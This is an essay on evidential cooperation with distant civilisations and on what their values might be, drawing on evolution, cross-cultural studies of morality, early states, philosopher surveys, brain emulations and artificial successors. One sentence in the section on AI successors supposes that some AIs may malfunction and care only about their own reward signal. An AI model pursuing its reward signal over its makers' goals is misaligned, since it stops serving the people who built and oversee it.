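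Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and arithmetic is the only case he works out. To reach conclusions about values, we would need moral rules as isolated as arithmetic, with no similar rules that would also work. Equal division may be one. If two equally powerful parties both want something, any unequal split requires a reason to favour one of them, while an equal split does not. But parties are often not equally powerful, and Curry and colleagues note that bargaining can then lead to shares in proportion to power. Most other moral rules have many workable alternatives that differ only slightly. A society can change who inherits a house without every other property rule collapsing, whereas changing the answer to 2 plus 2 would bring down the rest of arithmetic.

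Minsky also argues that other minds will have the concept of a goal, but they could have this concept whatever their goals are. He limits even this conclusion to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of their surroundings. Oesterheld thinks it possible that most superrational reasoners are AIs or have otherwise passed those stages, in which case Minsky's argument may not apply to them.

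### Bees, termites and lions

Darwin thought that an intelligent social animal might acquire a moral sense different from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871), unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He still expected such creatures to have a conscience, though they would disagree with us about which acts were right and which were wrong.

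Modern genetics makes his example a bigger problem for predicting values from kin selection, because the rule that favours helping a brother in most species can favour getting rid of him in honeybees. Male honeybees hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4, and kin selection favours helping him only if he gains more than four times as much reproductive success as she loses. By the end of summer, the males have few chances left to mate and are eating honey that the colony needs for winter, so the workers drive them out to die.

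Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in another comment on Curry and colleagues, give a similar example, the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the others. This also solves the problem of helping kin, but most people would reject it as a moral rule even if it saved more children than it killed.

The philosopher Michael Ruse took up the question in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, an essay in the same 1985 book as Minsky's. Ruse regards human morality as a product of evolution, so he cannot assume that creatures that reproduce differently would accept even a rule most humans consider beyond dispute. A year later he and the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that an intelligent alien species might approve of cannibalism, incest and killing one's parents.

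Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses similar examples against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Street suggests that if we had evolved to live like lions, males might feel it was right to kill another male's offspring. If we were more like social insects, we might care far more about the community than about ourselves. She thinks it is simpler to suppose that certain judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true, than that evolution gave us a capacity to detect moral truths, as a realist could reply. If she is right, natural selection would not have led other species to discover moral truths, and their starting values will resemble ours only to the extent that they evolved with a similar way of life.

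These are all thought experiments, and some of the imagined species might never develop science. Dunér argues in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity* that advanced technology requires a complex society with some system, such as ethics, for regulating collaboration. Honeybees regulate collaboration mostly by instinct, and a colony in which nearly all members have the same interests may have little use for moral rules. This is some reason to expect reasoners who study decision theory to be more independent of one another than honeybees are. But it does not rule out the lions, which cooperate despite having conflicting interests.

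### What human societies approve of

If cooperation shapes morals, people in every human society should at least approve of it. Curry and colleagues tested this with written descriptions of 60 societies from across the world, chosen to limit the influence of neighbours on each other. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 sources, and coders judged whether each one described any of the seven kinds of cooperation as good or bad.

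They found 962 moral judgements, and 961 approved of cooperation. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded that they approved of respecting property.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the study to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and measured how often the words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. They then used the hand-coded results to estimate how many societies held each value.

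| Value | Hand-coded, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (with generosity, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

In the hand-coded column, most societies where coders did not find a value had no relevant paragraph, so the low figures do not mean that those societies disapproved of it. Coders also found more of the seven values in societies with longer descriptions. Fairness scored low partly because coders counted only the division of disputed resources. They left out much of the general praise for sharing because they often couldn't tell whether the sharing was meant for relatives, friends or everyone.

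The absence of opposing societies is stronger evidence for some values than for others. Suppose we treat the societies with evidence on a value as independent random draws. All 54 societies with evidence on property favour it, so we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of human societies oppose it. Only nine have evidence on fairness, so although all nine favour it, as many as 28 per cent of human societies could oppose it.

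The near-unanimity is also less impressive because coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. These terms already imply approval, just as "theft" implies disapproval. The larger study has the same problem, because a word such as "clan" adds to the family score whether or not the passage praises families. In a comparison with the hand-coded results, the computer flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, but the human coders had found those values in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how often the values appear, but argue that it does so about equally in the old and new societies.

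When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs, they found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead of brave warriors. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal. The researchers interpret these as conflicts between cooperative values, such as bravery and property. That seems reasonable for the thefts, but the !Kung San apparently don't admire bravery in battle, so they don't seem to be weighing it against another value.

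Under Curry and colleagues' theory, people can condemn cooperation that interferes with some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves work together to rob a bank. This explains many exceptions, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. The psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would count against it, and mentions utilitarians who deny special duties to family and anarchists who reject obedience. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such views in the 60 societies and found none, so these are probably outliers.

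Even perfect agreement among humans might only reflect shared inherited social instincts, and studying more societies can't rule this out. With a correlation of 0.5, 60 societies count as 1.97 independent ones under the earlier formula for related cases, and 256 count as 1.99.

Kin selection, reciprocal help and deference to whoever already holds a resource all occur in species that are not closely related to us, so they do not depend on being human. But Bloom points out that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. Something else must have turned cooperation into morality in humans, and we do not know whether it would do so elsewhere.

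### Values that have little to do with cooperation

An extraterrestrial who knew only the seven cooperative values would have a poor idea of what humans care about. Bloom notes that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. He thinks much sexual morality is a biological accident, because disgust evolved for other purposes and people mistake it for a moral judgement. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that Curry and colleagues neglect disgust.

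Curry and colleagues answer that people moralise disgust when it helps solve a problem of cooperation. Leaving a corpse unburied can spread disease, for example, while eating rotten food mostly harms the eater. They accept that nobody understands sexual morality well yet, and that their theory may not explain everything.

Smith and Kurzban argue that many moral rules make people worse off. They cite India's ban on killing cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and hunger, and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides want. The anthropologist Marvin Harris had argued that the cow ban is useful because it stops hungry farmers from eating the animals they will need for ploughing. When scholars can explain the same rule as harmful and as beneficial, we should be wary of using such explanations to predict rules on other planets.

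If many rules are accidents that punishment keeps in place, each civilisation probably has many moral convictions that few others share. Most of these would have little weight in the compromise utility function, so a cooperator could ignore them without losing much. It would lose more by mistaking one of its own accidents for something universal. The seven cooperative values are less likely to be accidents, since each has a reason that does not depend on human history.

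We can know that a value is common without knowing how important it is. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the seven values differently. Some put family before the group, and others put the group first. Some insisted on revenge even when it divided the community. The philosopher David Wong gives an example from a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and justice. To decide how much weight family should have in a compromise, one would need to know how often civilisations put family first, as Confucius did here. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present. Alfano and colleagues measured how often the words for each value occurred, but they warn against directly comparing the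 figures for different values, because the word lists differ in length and some contain more common words.

### Loyal to whom, and fair by what standard?

Some of this variety is compatible with a good deal of underlying agreement. Oesterheld describes human values using moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. The theory divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Research by Haidt and his colleagues suggests that social conservatives tend to value all five, whereas liberals mainly value care and fairness. Oesterheld describes loyalty, authority and purity as more specific to particular tribes.

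Loyalty may be common wherever animals form groups, although each group is loyal to something different. A prediction that extraterrestrials value loyalty could therefore be right even if we have no idea whom they are loyal to. The content of such a value depends on who lives on their planet and what has happened to them.

Whether we can promote a distant agent's value of loyalty depends largely on how that value extends to other planets. If the agent wants only its own nation to flourish, nobody here can help, as with the Namuhs, who care only about Namuhs. But if it would like people everywhere to stand by their friends and communities, we can satisfy that wish without knowing anything about its nation. Only this second kind of preference counts as a far value. The same distinction applies to family, authority and property.

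The ethnographic studies provide little evidence of the second kind. Nearly all the paragraphs describe what people owe to relatives, neighbours, chiefs and others around them. Curry and colleagues even define respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". The Bedouin who praised cattle raids could have had strict rules about theft at home, but those rules wouldn't show that they wanted nobody anywhere to steal.

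Fairness seems easier to apply to strangers, but people disagree about what it requires. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, two players earned money that they then had to divide, and one did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally, so each favoured the division that paid them more.

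Henrich and colleagues measured how much such standards differ between cultures in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). They ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, mostly with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so a purely selfish proposer should offer as little as possible.

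No society fitted this prediction, but average offers varied widely. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the money, and responders hardly ever refused. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused even offers above half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

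Differences in daily life explained part of this variation. Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and where people depended more on working with others outside their families. In Lamalera, whaling needs large crews who must divide the catch, whereas Machiguenga families do most of their work alone. Curry and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that equal shares are a widespread rule. Equal offers were common in many of the groups, but someone who knew only the Machiguenga would have predicted Lamalera's offers badly, even though both groups are human.

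The results still suggest that we may be able to make conditional predictions, such as that beings who often depend on strangers will have stronger norms for sharing with them than beings who mostly rely on relatives. Superrational reasoners with advanced technology probably belong to the first group, if Dunér is right about what technology requires. But 15 societies are a small sample for inferring what causes a norm, and people who already trusted outsiders may have been more willing to trade with them.

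### States in two hemispheres

Institutions offer a rare chance to compare long, largely separate histories. People reached the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, before any known farming. States then arose independently in both hemispheres, first in Mesopotamia and Egypt more than 5,000 years ago, and about 3,000 years later in Mesoamerica and the Andes. When the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century, they easily recognised the rulers, nobles, priests, tax collectors, courts and armies they found there.

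| Institution or technology | Mesopotamia | Mesoamerica | Andes under the Inca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who collected taxes or labour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priests and monumental temples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official records | Writing on clay | Writing with glyphs | Knotted cords, no known writing |
| Money | Weighed silver and grain | Cacao beans and cloth | No general currency |
| Wheeled transport | Carts | None, though some figurines had wheels | None |

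The most consistent similarity was a hierarchy that could take goods or labour from many people for common projects, for war and for the rulers' own use. All three regions also developed ways of keeping accounts. But the Inca governed millions of people without writing or a general currency, so a historian who knew only Mesopotamia would be wrong to infer that a large state needs either.

A list of places where states arose omits places such as the highlands of New Guinea, where people farmed for thousands of years without forming one. Joram Mayshar and colleagues argue that states develop where farmers depend on cereals, because rulers can easily take a share of crops that ripen all at once and keep well. Roots are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them. If they are right, whether a planet has states may depend partly on its edible plants.

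The largest comparison, *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin and colleagues, 2018), used records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. It combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and money. The single score that best summarised all nine captured about three-quarters of the variation. If every pair of measures were equally correlated, this would require a correlation of about 0.72. Large societies in many parts of the world usually also had complex governments and good ways of keeping records.

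The finding supports the view that human societies grow more complex in broadly similar ways, but it has several limitations. Some of the measures are bound to rise together, since a society with a very large capital must also have a large population. The 414 cases are not independent, because many are successive states in the same region that inherited institutions from their predecessors. The researchers also had to estimate missing values statistically, and much of the data for ancient societies is missing.

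Missing evidence has already affected related research. *Gods are watching and so what?* reports that beliefs in gods who punish immorality are more common in larger and more stratified societies, but warns that such studies suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated classifications of beliefs. In 2019 a team including Turchin used the same historical databank to argue that such gods appeared only after societies had become complex. The team retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that it had often treated missing evidence about these gods as evidence that a society had none.

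Turchin and colleagues' score also leaves out much of what people care about in a society. Two states with the same population, roads and number of officials could differ in whether they allow slavery and whether a king or an elected council rules them. These differences could matter more to a cooperator than the number of administrative levels, since many agents may value freedom or just treatment wherever they occur.

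All of these societies were human. People in the two hemispheres separated long after our species evolved, so both groups already had language, long childhoods, family ties and a dislike of cheats. We can infer what humans tend to build once they farm and live close together, which is more than we could learn from Mesopotamia alone. A species with a different kind of family might not have the main problem that a state solves, which is getting very large numbers of unrelated individuals to obey the same rules.

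## Do those who reason about cooperation differ from their civilisations?

Evidence about whole societies may be misleading, because the compromise utility function contains only the values of superrational reasoners, who may be a small and unusual part of any society. If a few thousand people on a planet of devout nationalists thought about correlated choices, only those few thousand would belong in the compromise. Oesterheld points out that cooperating superrationally with nineteen people who mock superrationality whenever they can would be fruitless, because one's own choice is no evidence about theirs.

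Reasoners also differ in how much they can do for others, so Oesterheld would give less weight to civilisations that die out or never spread into space. It is unclear how much less, because he also thinks cooperators should help some agents who cannot help them in return.

To predict how a typical cooperator differs from a typical civilisation, we have to ask who accepts an unusual decision theory, who cares about distant places, who survives, who expands, and what kind of minds come afterwards. Even mild filters can have a large combined effect. Suppose two value systems start out equally common, but holders of one are twice as likely to pass each of four filters. They end up sixteen times as numerous, or 94 per cent of the total. If they are instead twice as likely to pass two of the filters and half as likely to pass the other two, the proportions don't change. We therefore need to know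 which values each filter favours.

### Newcomb's problem as a test

Few people have an opinion about superrationality, but many philosophers have one about Newcomb's problem. In the usual version of that choice between one box and two, the small, certain sum is $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. If the predictor is right with probability p, someone who takes one box can expect

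p × $1,000,000,

and someone who takes both can expect

(1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory calculates a higher expected payoff for taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005, so it favours one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. A causal decision theorist answers that the million is either there already or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Most decision theorists think the same disagreement arises over whether to cooperate with an opponent whose choice is strongly correlated with one's own, so one-boxers are a rough stand-in for people who might accept superrationality.

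Oesterheld used the survey of philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014 to see which other views correlate with one-boxing and two-boxing. Even the strongest correlations were weak. One-boxing correlated with seeing one's own work as Wittgensteinian (0.15) and with rejecting physicalism about the mind (0.14). Two-boxing correlated with the view that past, present and future are equally real (0.14), with not being a communitarian (0.13) and with atheism (0.13). If one-boxing and another view each had the support of half of philosophers, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57 per cent of those who held the other view took one box, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't.

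Hardly any of these are views about what matters. The survey also asked about the trolley problem, in which pulling a switch saves five people and kills one. Those answers correlated too weakly with answers to Newcomb's problem for Oesterheld to report the correlation. He considers the results inconclusive. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey in 2020, two-boxers still outnumbered one-boxers, by about 39 per cent to 31.

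The members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, are very different from the general population. In their surveys of 2012 and 2013, one-boxing was about ten times as common as two-boxing. In 2009, most said they would cooperate with each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They were also overwhelmingly liberal, with only a few per cent calling themselves conservative. Many were consequentialists, and they cared more about animals than the average person in a Western industrialised country.

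The LessWrong figures don't show that superrational reasoners everywhere are liberal consequentialists who care about animals. LessWrong is one community, and its members developed two of the newer decision theories in their own discussions. People who join for one of its ideas hear arguments for the others, so members could share these views even if the views have no deeper connection. The philosophers' survey supports this possibility, because answers to Newcomb's problem barely correlated with moral views there. Oesterheld himself treats the LessWrong figures as weak evidence, even about civilisations very similar to ours.

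### Early adopters

Today's superrational reasoners may also be unusual because the idea is new. In 1970, using a computer required skills that most people had neither the time nor the wish to learn. The few who did learn them improved the technology, and ordinary people soon outnumbered them. Oesterheld thinks something similar could happen with superrationality. Its first supporters have to enjoy obscure thought experiments, but later ones can learn it from others. He doubts that the idea will spread as widely as computers, but the average superrational reasoner may still end up closer to the average person than a survey today would suggest.

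He also lists traits that might make someone more likely to accept the idea. People whose values are far from the mainstream have more to gain from cooperation. People used to thinking of goals as utility functions will more easily notice that agents can have preferences about each other's universes, so game theorists and AI researchers might be more likely to accept it. A person also has to believe that others are similar enough to reason alike, and some research suggests that conservatives are more inclined to see themselves as similar to others. That would make conservatives more likely to accept the idea, the opposite of what the LessWrong surveys suggest.

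For now, CLR suggests cooperating with the value systems we know well, especially those with some supporters who are sympathetic to this kind of reasoning. This prioritises groups that may contain cooperators, but it can't correct for all the groups being human.

### Could good reasoning lead everyone to the same values?

If reasoning changes what people want, surveys of present opinion could matter much less. Some moral realists believe that any rational agent who investigates morality will eventually discover and accept the moral facts. If so, agents who reason well about decision theory might also have good morals. We could then predict what distant cooperators want by working out what is right, without using biology or history. Cooperators would also have nothing to trade, since they would all be pursuing the same ends, although they might still need to coordinate.

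Oesterheld replies with orthogonality, the claim that skill at achieving goals is compatible with almost any goals. His example is twenty sadists who play the donation game with hours of torture as the payoff. Cooperating gets each of them more of what he wants, but defecting would be the moral choice because it would lead to less torture. A decision theory that told them to defect for this reason would be useless to them, because they don't want less torture.

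Superrational cooperation requires only the ordinary kind of decision theory, which an agent with immoral goals would do better by using. One could object that a fully rational sadist would stop being a sadist, and Oesterheld allows that someone could combine a decision theory with a correct moral view and call the result rationality. But defining rationality that way would not prevent a sadist from using ordinary decision theory.

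Orthogonality implies that a mind could combine superrationality with terrible values, as the sadists do, but to predict what distant civilisations value we need to know how often evolution produces such minds. A moral realist can accept that they are possible and still expect creatures who reflect for long enough to reach similar views, just as most people who study arithmetic come to agree about it. Oesterheld accepts the distinction between what is possible and what is common, and he expects some correlation between values and decision theories in practice, but he thinks it very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much.

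Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that decision theory must consider more than what an action causes, but they have very different values. Their disagreement is evidence against rapid convergence on shared values, but only weak evidence about what would happen after a thousand years of reflection. A moral realist can also always say that at least one of them has made a mistake.

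Moral realism doesn't establish convergence either. There could be moral facts that nobody can find out, or that people find out and then ignore. Externalists hold that someone can recognise a duty without feeling any motive to act on it, so an externalist can be a moral realist and still expect sadists to remain sadists. We could predict the values of distant reasoners from morality alone only if moral facts existed, the reasoners discovered them and cared about them, and we knew the facts ourselves. Learning those facts is not much easier than guessing extraterrestrials' values directly.

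### Who cares about places they will never see?

Selecting people who care about distant places selects for values directly, whereas selecting people who accept a particular decision theory does so only if that acceptance happens to be connected to their values. Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charity, and they usually prefer local causes even when the money would do more good abroad. Oesterheld infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near.

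Some people presumably don't care about other parts of the universe. In a discussion of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (2024), an introduction to ECL, one of its writers agrees that the argument assumes people do care, and that it has less practical relevance for anyone who cares little. Those who cooperate should therefore care more about distant strangers than others in their civilisation do. This is one of the few things we can say about them without evidence from Earth, because it follows from the conditions for taking part.

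If someone reasons about cooperating with distant civilisations, we can infer how far their concern reaches but very little about what they want. A missionary who wants every planet to worship correctly could reason this way as easily as someone who wants every planet to be free of suffering.

Cooperators also have to care about outcomes. This condition probably excludes few people completely, because most people who reject consequentialism as a theory still want fewer deaths. In the 2014 survey, only 24 per cent of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, while 44 per cent favoured ethical theories based on duty or virtue, but 68 per cent would pull the switch in the trolley problem and only 8 per cent would not. The condition may still exclude much of what these people value, such as a duty to keep their own promises, which another civilisation cannot carry out for them.

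### Surviving and expanding

Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, which is puzzling given how many stars there are. One explanation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, is that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that settles space is very hard to get past. If the hard step comes early, such as the origin of complex cells, it makes civilisations rare without favouring any particular values. But if most civilisations destroy themselves later, the survivors may be unusual. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld considers several ways this could happen.

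| What stops most civilisations | Who would be over-represented afterwards |
|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful civilisations |
| Dangers that need large-scale cooperation to avoid, such as climate change | Civilisations that coordinate well |
| Dangerous research | Cautious ones that can restrain their curiosity |
| Lack of interest in settling space | Adventurous ones |
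| Asteroids or exploding stars | None in particular |

The table is less informative about values than it looks. A civilisation could avoid nuclear war because its people are tolerant and democratic, because they all have the same beliefs, or because a world dictatorship forbids disagreement. These civilisations would all be peaceful, but their values would be very different. A catastrophe could also change a civilisation's values without destroying it, which would make the values that people tend to have after catastrophes more common. Oesterheld says these ideas are all speculative and should not have strong practical implications without further study.

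Expansion could matter more than survival because it can create such large differences in influence. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred expands to ten thousand star systems while the others each keep one. The expanding civilisations then control about 99 per cent of all occupied systems. Selection could continue among the settlers, since groups that stop expanding are likely to fall behind those that continue.

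The review *The convergent path to the stars* argues that evolution, various filters and competitions in which the winner takes nearly everything should make us expect a narrower range of values among those who shape space-faring civilisations. This may be right about their attitude to expansion, but people can want more territory for many reasons, such as creating happy lives, spreading a religion, satisfying their curiosity or staying ahead of rivals. Selection acts on whether they expand, and hardly at all on what they do with a planet once they have secured it. Expansionist cooperators could therefore still disagree about nearly everything we would want to predict.

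Some of the filters may also favour opposing traits. Caution helps a civilisation survive its own inventions, while adventurousness helps it leave its home planet. We don't know which effect is larger, or whether expansionists are more or less likely to accept superrationality.

### Emulated minds

If a civilisation learns to copy brains into software, the copies may have much better reasons to think about correlated choices than their originals did. Oesterheld points out in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that one could make nineteen copies of an emulated woman and have all twenty play the donation game. This is only a thought experiment for biological people, but emulations would often deal with recent copies of themselves, and those who recognised that their choices were correlated could benefit. He expects emulations to take non-causal decision theories more seriously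 than humans do, although ordinary cooperation might remain more important in their daily lives.

Their values might change too. Oesterheld draws on Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a hypothetical economy of emulations. Employers would copy the most productive workers, and workers who refused to create short-lived copies would lose out to those who agreed. Emulations might therefore come to care more about the survival of a group of copies than about any individual copy, much as some conservationists care more about a species than about any individual animal.

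Emulations might care more about animals because they wouldn't need to eat meat, but less about suffering because they would rarely suffer. Hanson expects competition to keep them poor, and thinks poverty would bring back values common in farming societies, such as religion, self-sacrifice and respect for authority. The LessWrong surveys would lead us to expect the opposite. Oesterheld thinks that none of these arguments should change our probabilities by more than a few percentage points.

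Prediction is harder still if Hanson is right that copies of about a thousand people would dominate such a world, because the values of trillions of minds would then depend on which people were scanned. Even a good theory of a species' average values would be a poor guide to the values of a thousand members whom employers had selected for being hard-working.

### Artificial successors

Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligent AI, because evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. AIs may therefore hold much of the influence that matters for ECL. Others can read and copy an AI's source code, so reasoning about correlated choices may be more relevant to AIs than to any biological species.

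According to Oesterheld's *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, the values of such AIs would largely depend on what their makers want and what their makers are able to build. If it is hard to give an AI a complete set of values, many AIs may have a simplified version that someone programmed in, or a procedure for learning values from others. Some may malfunction and care only about their own reward signal. These would have little interest in the rest of the universe, so they would not be part of the cooperating population, however powerful they became.

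A simplified goal could be much harder to predict than a human morality, even if it is easier to describe. We might guess that a social species values fairness, but not which crude measure of fairness its engineers would write into a machine, or whether they would make a mistake. Oesterheld says that AI safety research is too young for anyone to know how AIs' values will differ from their makers'.

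Oesterheld also considers whether AIs would be worth cooperating with. Their decisions may correlate with ours more weakly than those of other evolved minds do, which would raise the benefit needed to justify helping them. A superintelligent AI might even know enough about humans to predict what we do, and then its own choice would give it no further evidence about our behaviour. Oesterheld answers that an AI will probably think about superrationality before it has learned that much, and should commit itself to cooperating at that point. On balance, he thinks we should try to cooperate with AIs.

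Researchers can at least put these problems to existing AI systems. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) gave language models from several companies some questions with an answer that all decision theorists would accept and others on which decision theorists disagree. The models' attitudes varied a good deal, but those that did better on the uncontested questions tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory on the contested ones.

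If this trend continued and held for AIs in general, most advanced AIs might be open to superrationality. But these models learned from human writing, including arguments for and against one-boxing, so the trend may reflect which arguments they absorbed. A model's questionnaire answers may also differ from what it would do with something at stake, and companies have since released far more capable models than those tested. A cooperator would also have to know a model's goals, which can't be inferred from an inclination towards evidential decision theory.

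### Do agents correlate mainly with those who share their values?

All of this assumes that agents with different values can be correlated enough to cooperate. DiGiovanni doubts this and argues that ECL may give no practical guidance, at least to humans and early AIs, and probably not to advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

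Suppose a woman who cares about suffering is deciding whether to spend some of her money on art for the sake of distant art lovers. She considers how much suffering the money could otherwise prevent. Someone elsewhere with the same values weighs the same considerations, so her decision is good evidence about his. An art lover deciding whether to relieve suffering faces a similar problem but has different facts to consider, and he may well decide differently.

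We can work out how much this matters by adding correlation to Treutlein's point that like-valued agents compromise as well. Suppose two value systems have equally many supporters. An agent that compromises gives up c by its own values and produces b for the other side. Let s be its decision correlation with each agent that shares its values, and d its correlation with each agent on the other side. If it compromises, it should expect a loss of s × c for each like-valued agent and a gain of d × b for each of the others. Compromise is therefore worthwhile when

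b / c > s / d.

If the two correlations, s and d, are equal, the benefit only has to exceed the loss. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.05, the benefit has to be more than ten times the loss, and probably far fewer opportunities meet that condition.

Being in a minority doesn't avoid the problem. If the other side has nine times as many supporters, the minority needs a benefit only slightly larger than what it gives up, but the majority needs one 90 times what it gives up and will refuse. The minority can make the offer more attractive by having each member give nine times as much, but then both sides again need a benefit ten times what they give up.

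A negative correlation would be worse still, because cooperating would then be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld thinks this is implausible, since learning that one random agent cooperates should make us expect slightly more cooperation from the rest. He also shows that among n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs, a measure of how far their choices vary together, can't be lower than −1 / (4(n − 1)), which is practically zero for a large population. But two equal camps that always agree internally and always do the opposite of each other have exactly this average covariance, and the camps could never cooperate with each other. So the result doesn't resolve a worry about values in particular.

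In 2017, Oesterheld had already considered a stronger version of DiGiovanni's worry, that people might correlate only with near-copies of themselves. He replied that a decision theory is compatible with many kinds of mind and all kinds of values, though he admitted that there is no agreed theory of how such correlations work. His reply makes it reasonable to think that d is above zero, but doesn't show that it is anywhere near s.

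A better reply is to make the decision more abstract. An agent could ask whether to commit itself to promoting the compromise from now on, rather than whether to give up a certain amount of relief of suffering for a certain amount of art. Agents with very different values face the question about commitment in much the same form, so their answers might be closely correlated.

Such a commitment is hard to keep. A person who resolves today to promote other values has to decide again when she could spend the money on her own cause, and that later decision is concrete. If the later decision is what counts, the argument from abstraction doesn't help. An AI that could reliably bind its future choices might be in a better position, provided it did so before learning too much about its circumstances. People can nudge themselves, for instance by spending time with those who have other values, but this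 falls far short of committing to the compromise. They might also regret a lasting change in their values if they later found a flaw in the argument for it.

Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, reaches a similar practical conclusion based only on our ignorance. He argues that we know so little about the values of those who decide as we do that acting on ECL is far more likely to harm our goals than to produce gains from trade. He wrote the post in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. His conclusion is hard to avoid for detailed values, because we know so little about the filters. It seems too strong for concerns that evolution would tend to produce in many social species, unless DiGiovanni is also right about correlation.

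If he is right, research on the values of very different civilisations is much less useful in practice, because even an accurate list of those values would mostly describe agents who don't decide as we do. The agents who do decide as we do would largely share our values, so we could learn what they want by examining what we want. Coordinating with them might still be useful, but it would seldom require us to promote anything we don't already care about.

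Even so, agents could cooperate in one way, by contributing to things they all want for moral reasons. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses such goods, like less poverty in distant countries, which many people want but each values less than their own private interests. Everyone can be better off if they all contribute, and Forethought tentatively suggests encouraging ECL partly for this reason. Suppose a hundred agents each have one unit of resources, which is worth 10 to its owner if spent privately and 1 to each of the hundred if spent on the shared good. If they chose independently, each would spend it privately. But if their decisions have a correlation above 9/99, or about 0.09, each does better by contributing. Because all hundred have the same moral concerns, this works even if agents correlate only with those who share their moral values, and none of them has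 to guess what a stranger wants.

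## How much detail does cooperation need?

If distant civilisations already want the same things we do, we can cooperate without having to guess their goals. Most cooperation would be harder, because it means promoting goals that we don't share and know only roughly. Whether rough knowledge is enough depends on what happens when part of it is wrong.

### If one thing is missing

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human morality in reliable detail. Under this thesis, the fragility of value, a small omission can be enough to cause such a loss. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Another mind might produce the feeling of discovery, or of having found the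 perfect lover, without any discoveries or lovers. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

Suppose an outcome has ten equally important components, each scored from 0 to 1. If its worth is the average of the scores, leaving out one component reduces it by 10 per cent. If its worth is their product, leaving out one reduces it to zero, and getting each of them 90 per cent right yields only 35 per cent of the maximum. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that human values are more like the product.

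Oesterheld extends the claim to any evolved being, arguing that resources used on its behalf will do it almost no good unless whoever uses them knows its values in detail. Yudkowsky also gives us a reason to expect that we don't know them. He argues that boredom need not evolve everywhere, even if it is useful, because an efficient mind would explore only until it had a good enough option and would then mostly stick with it. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is the form that exploration happened to take in humans. If so, other species may not need novelty, which we can't do without, and may need things that have never occurred to us.

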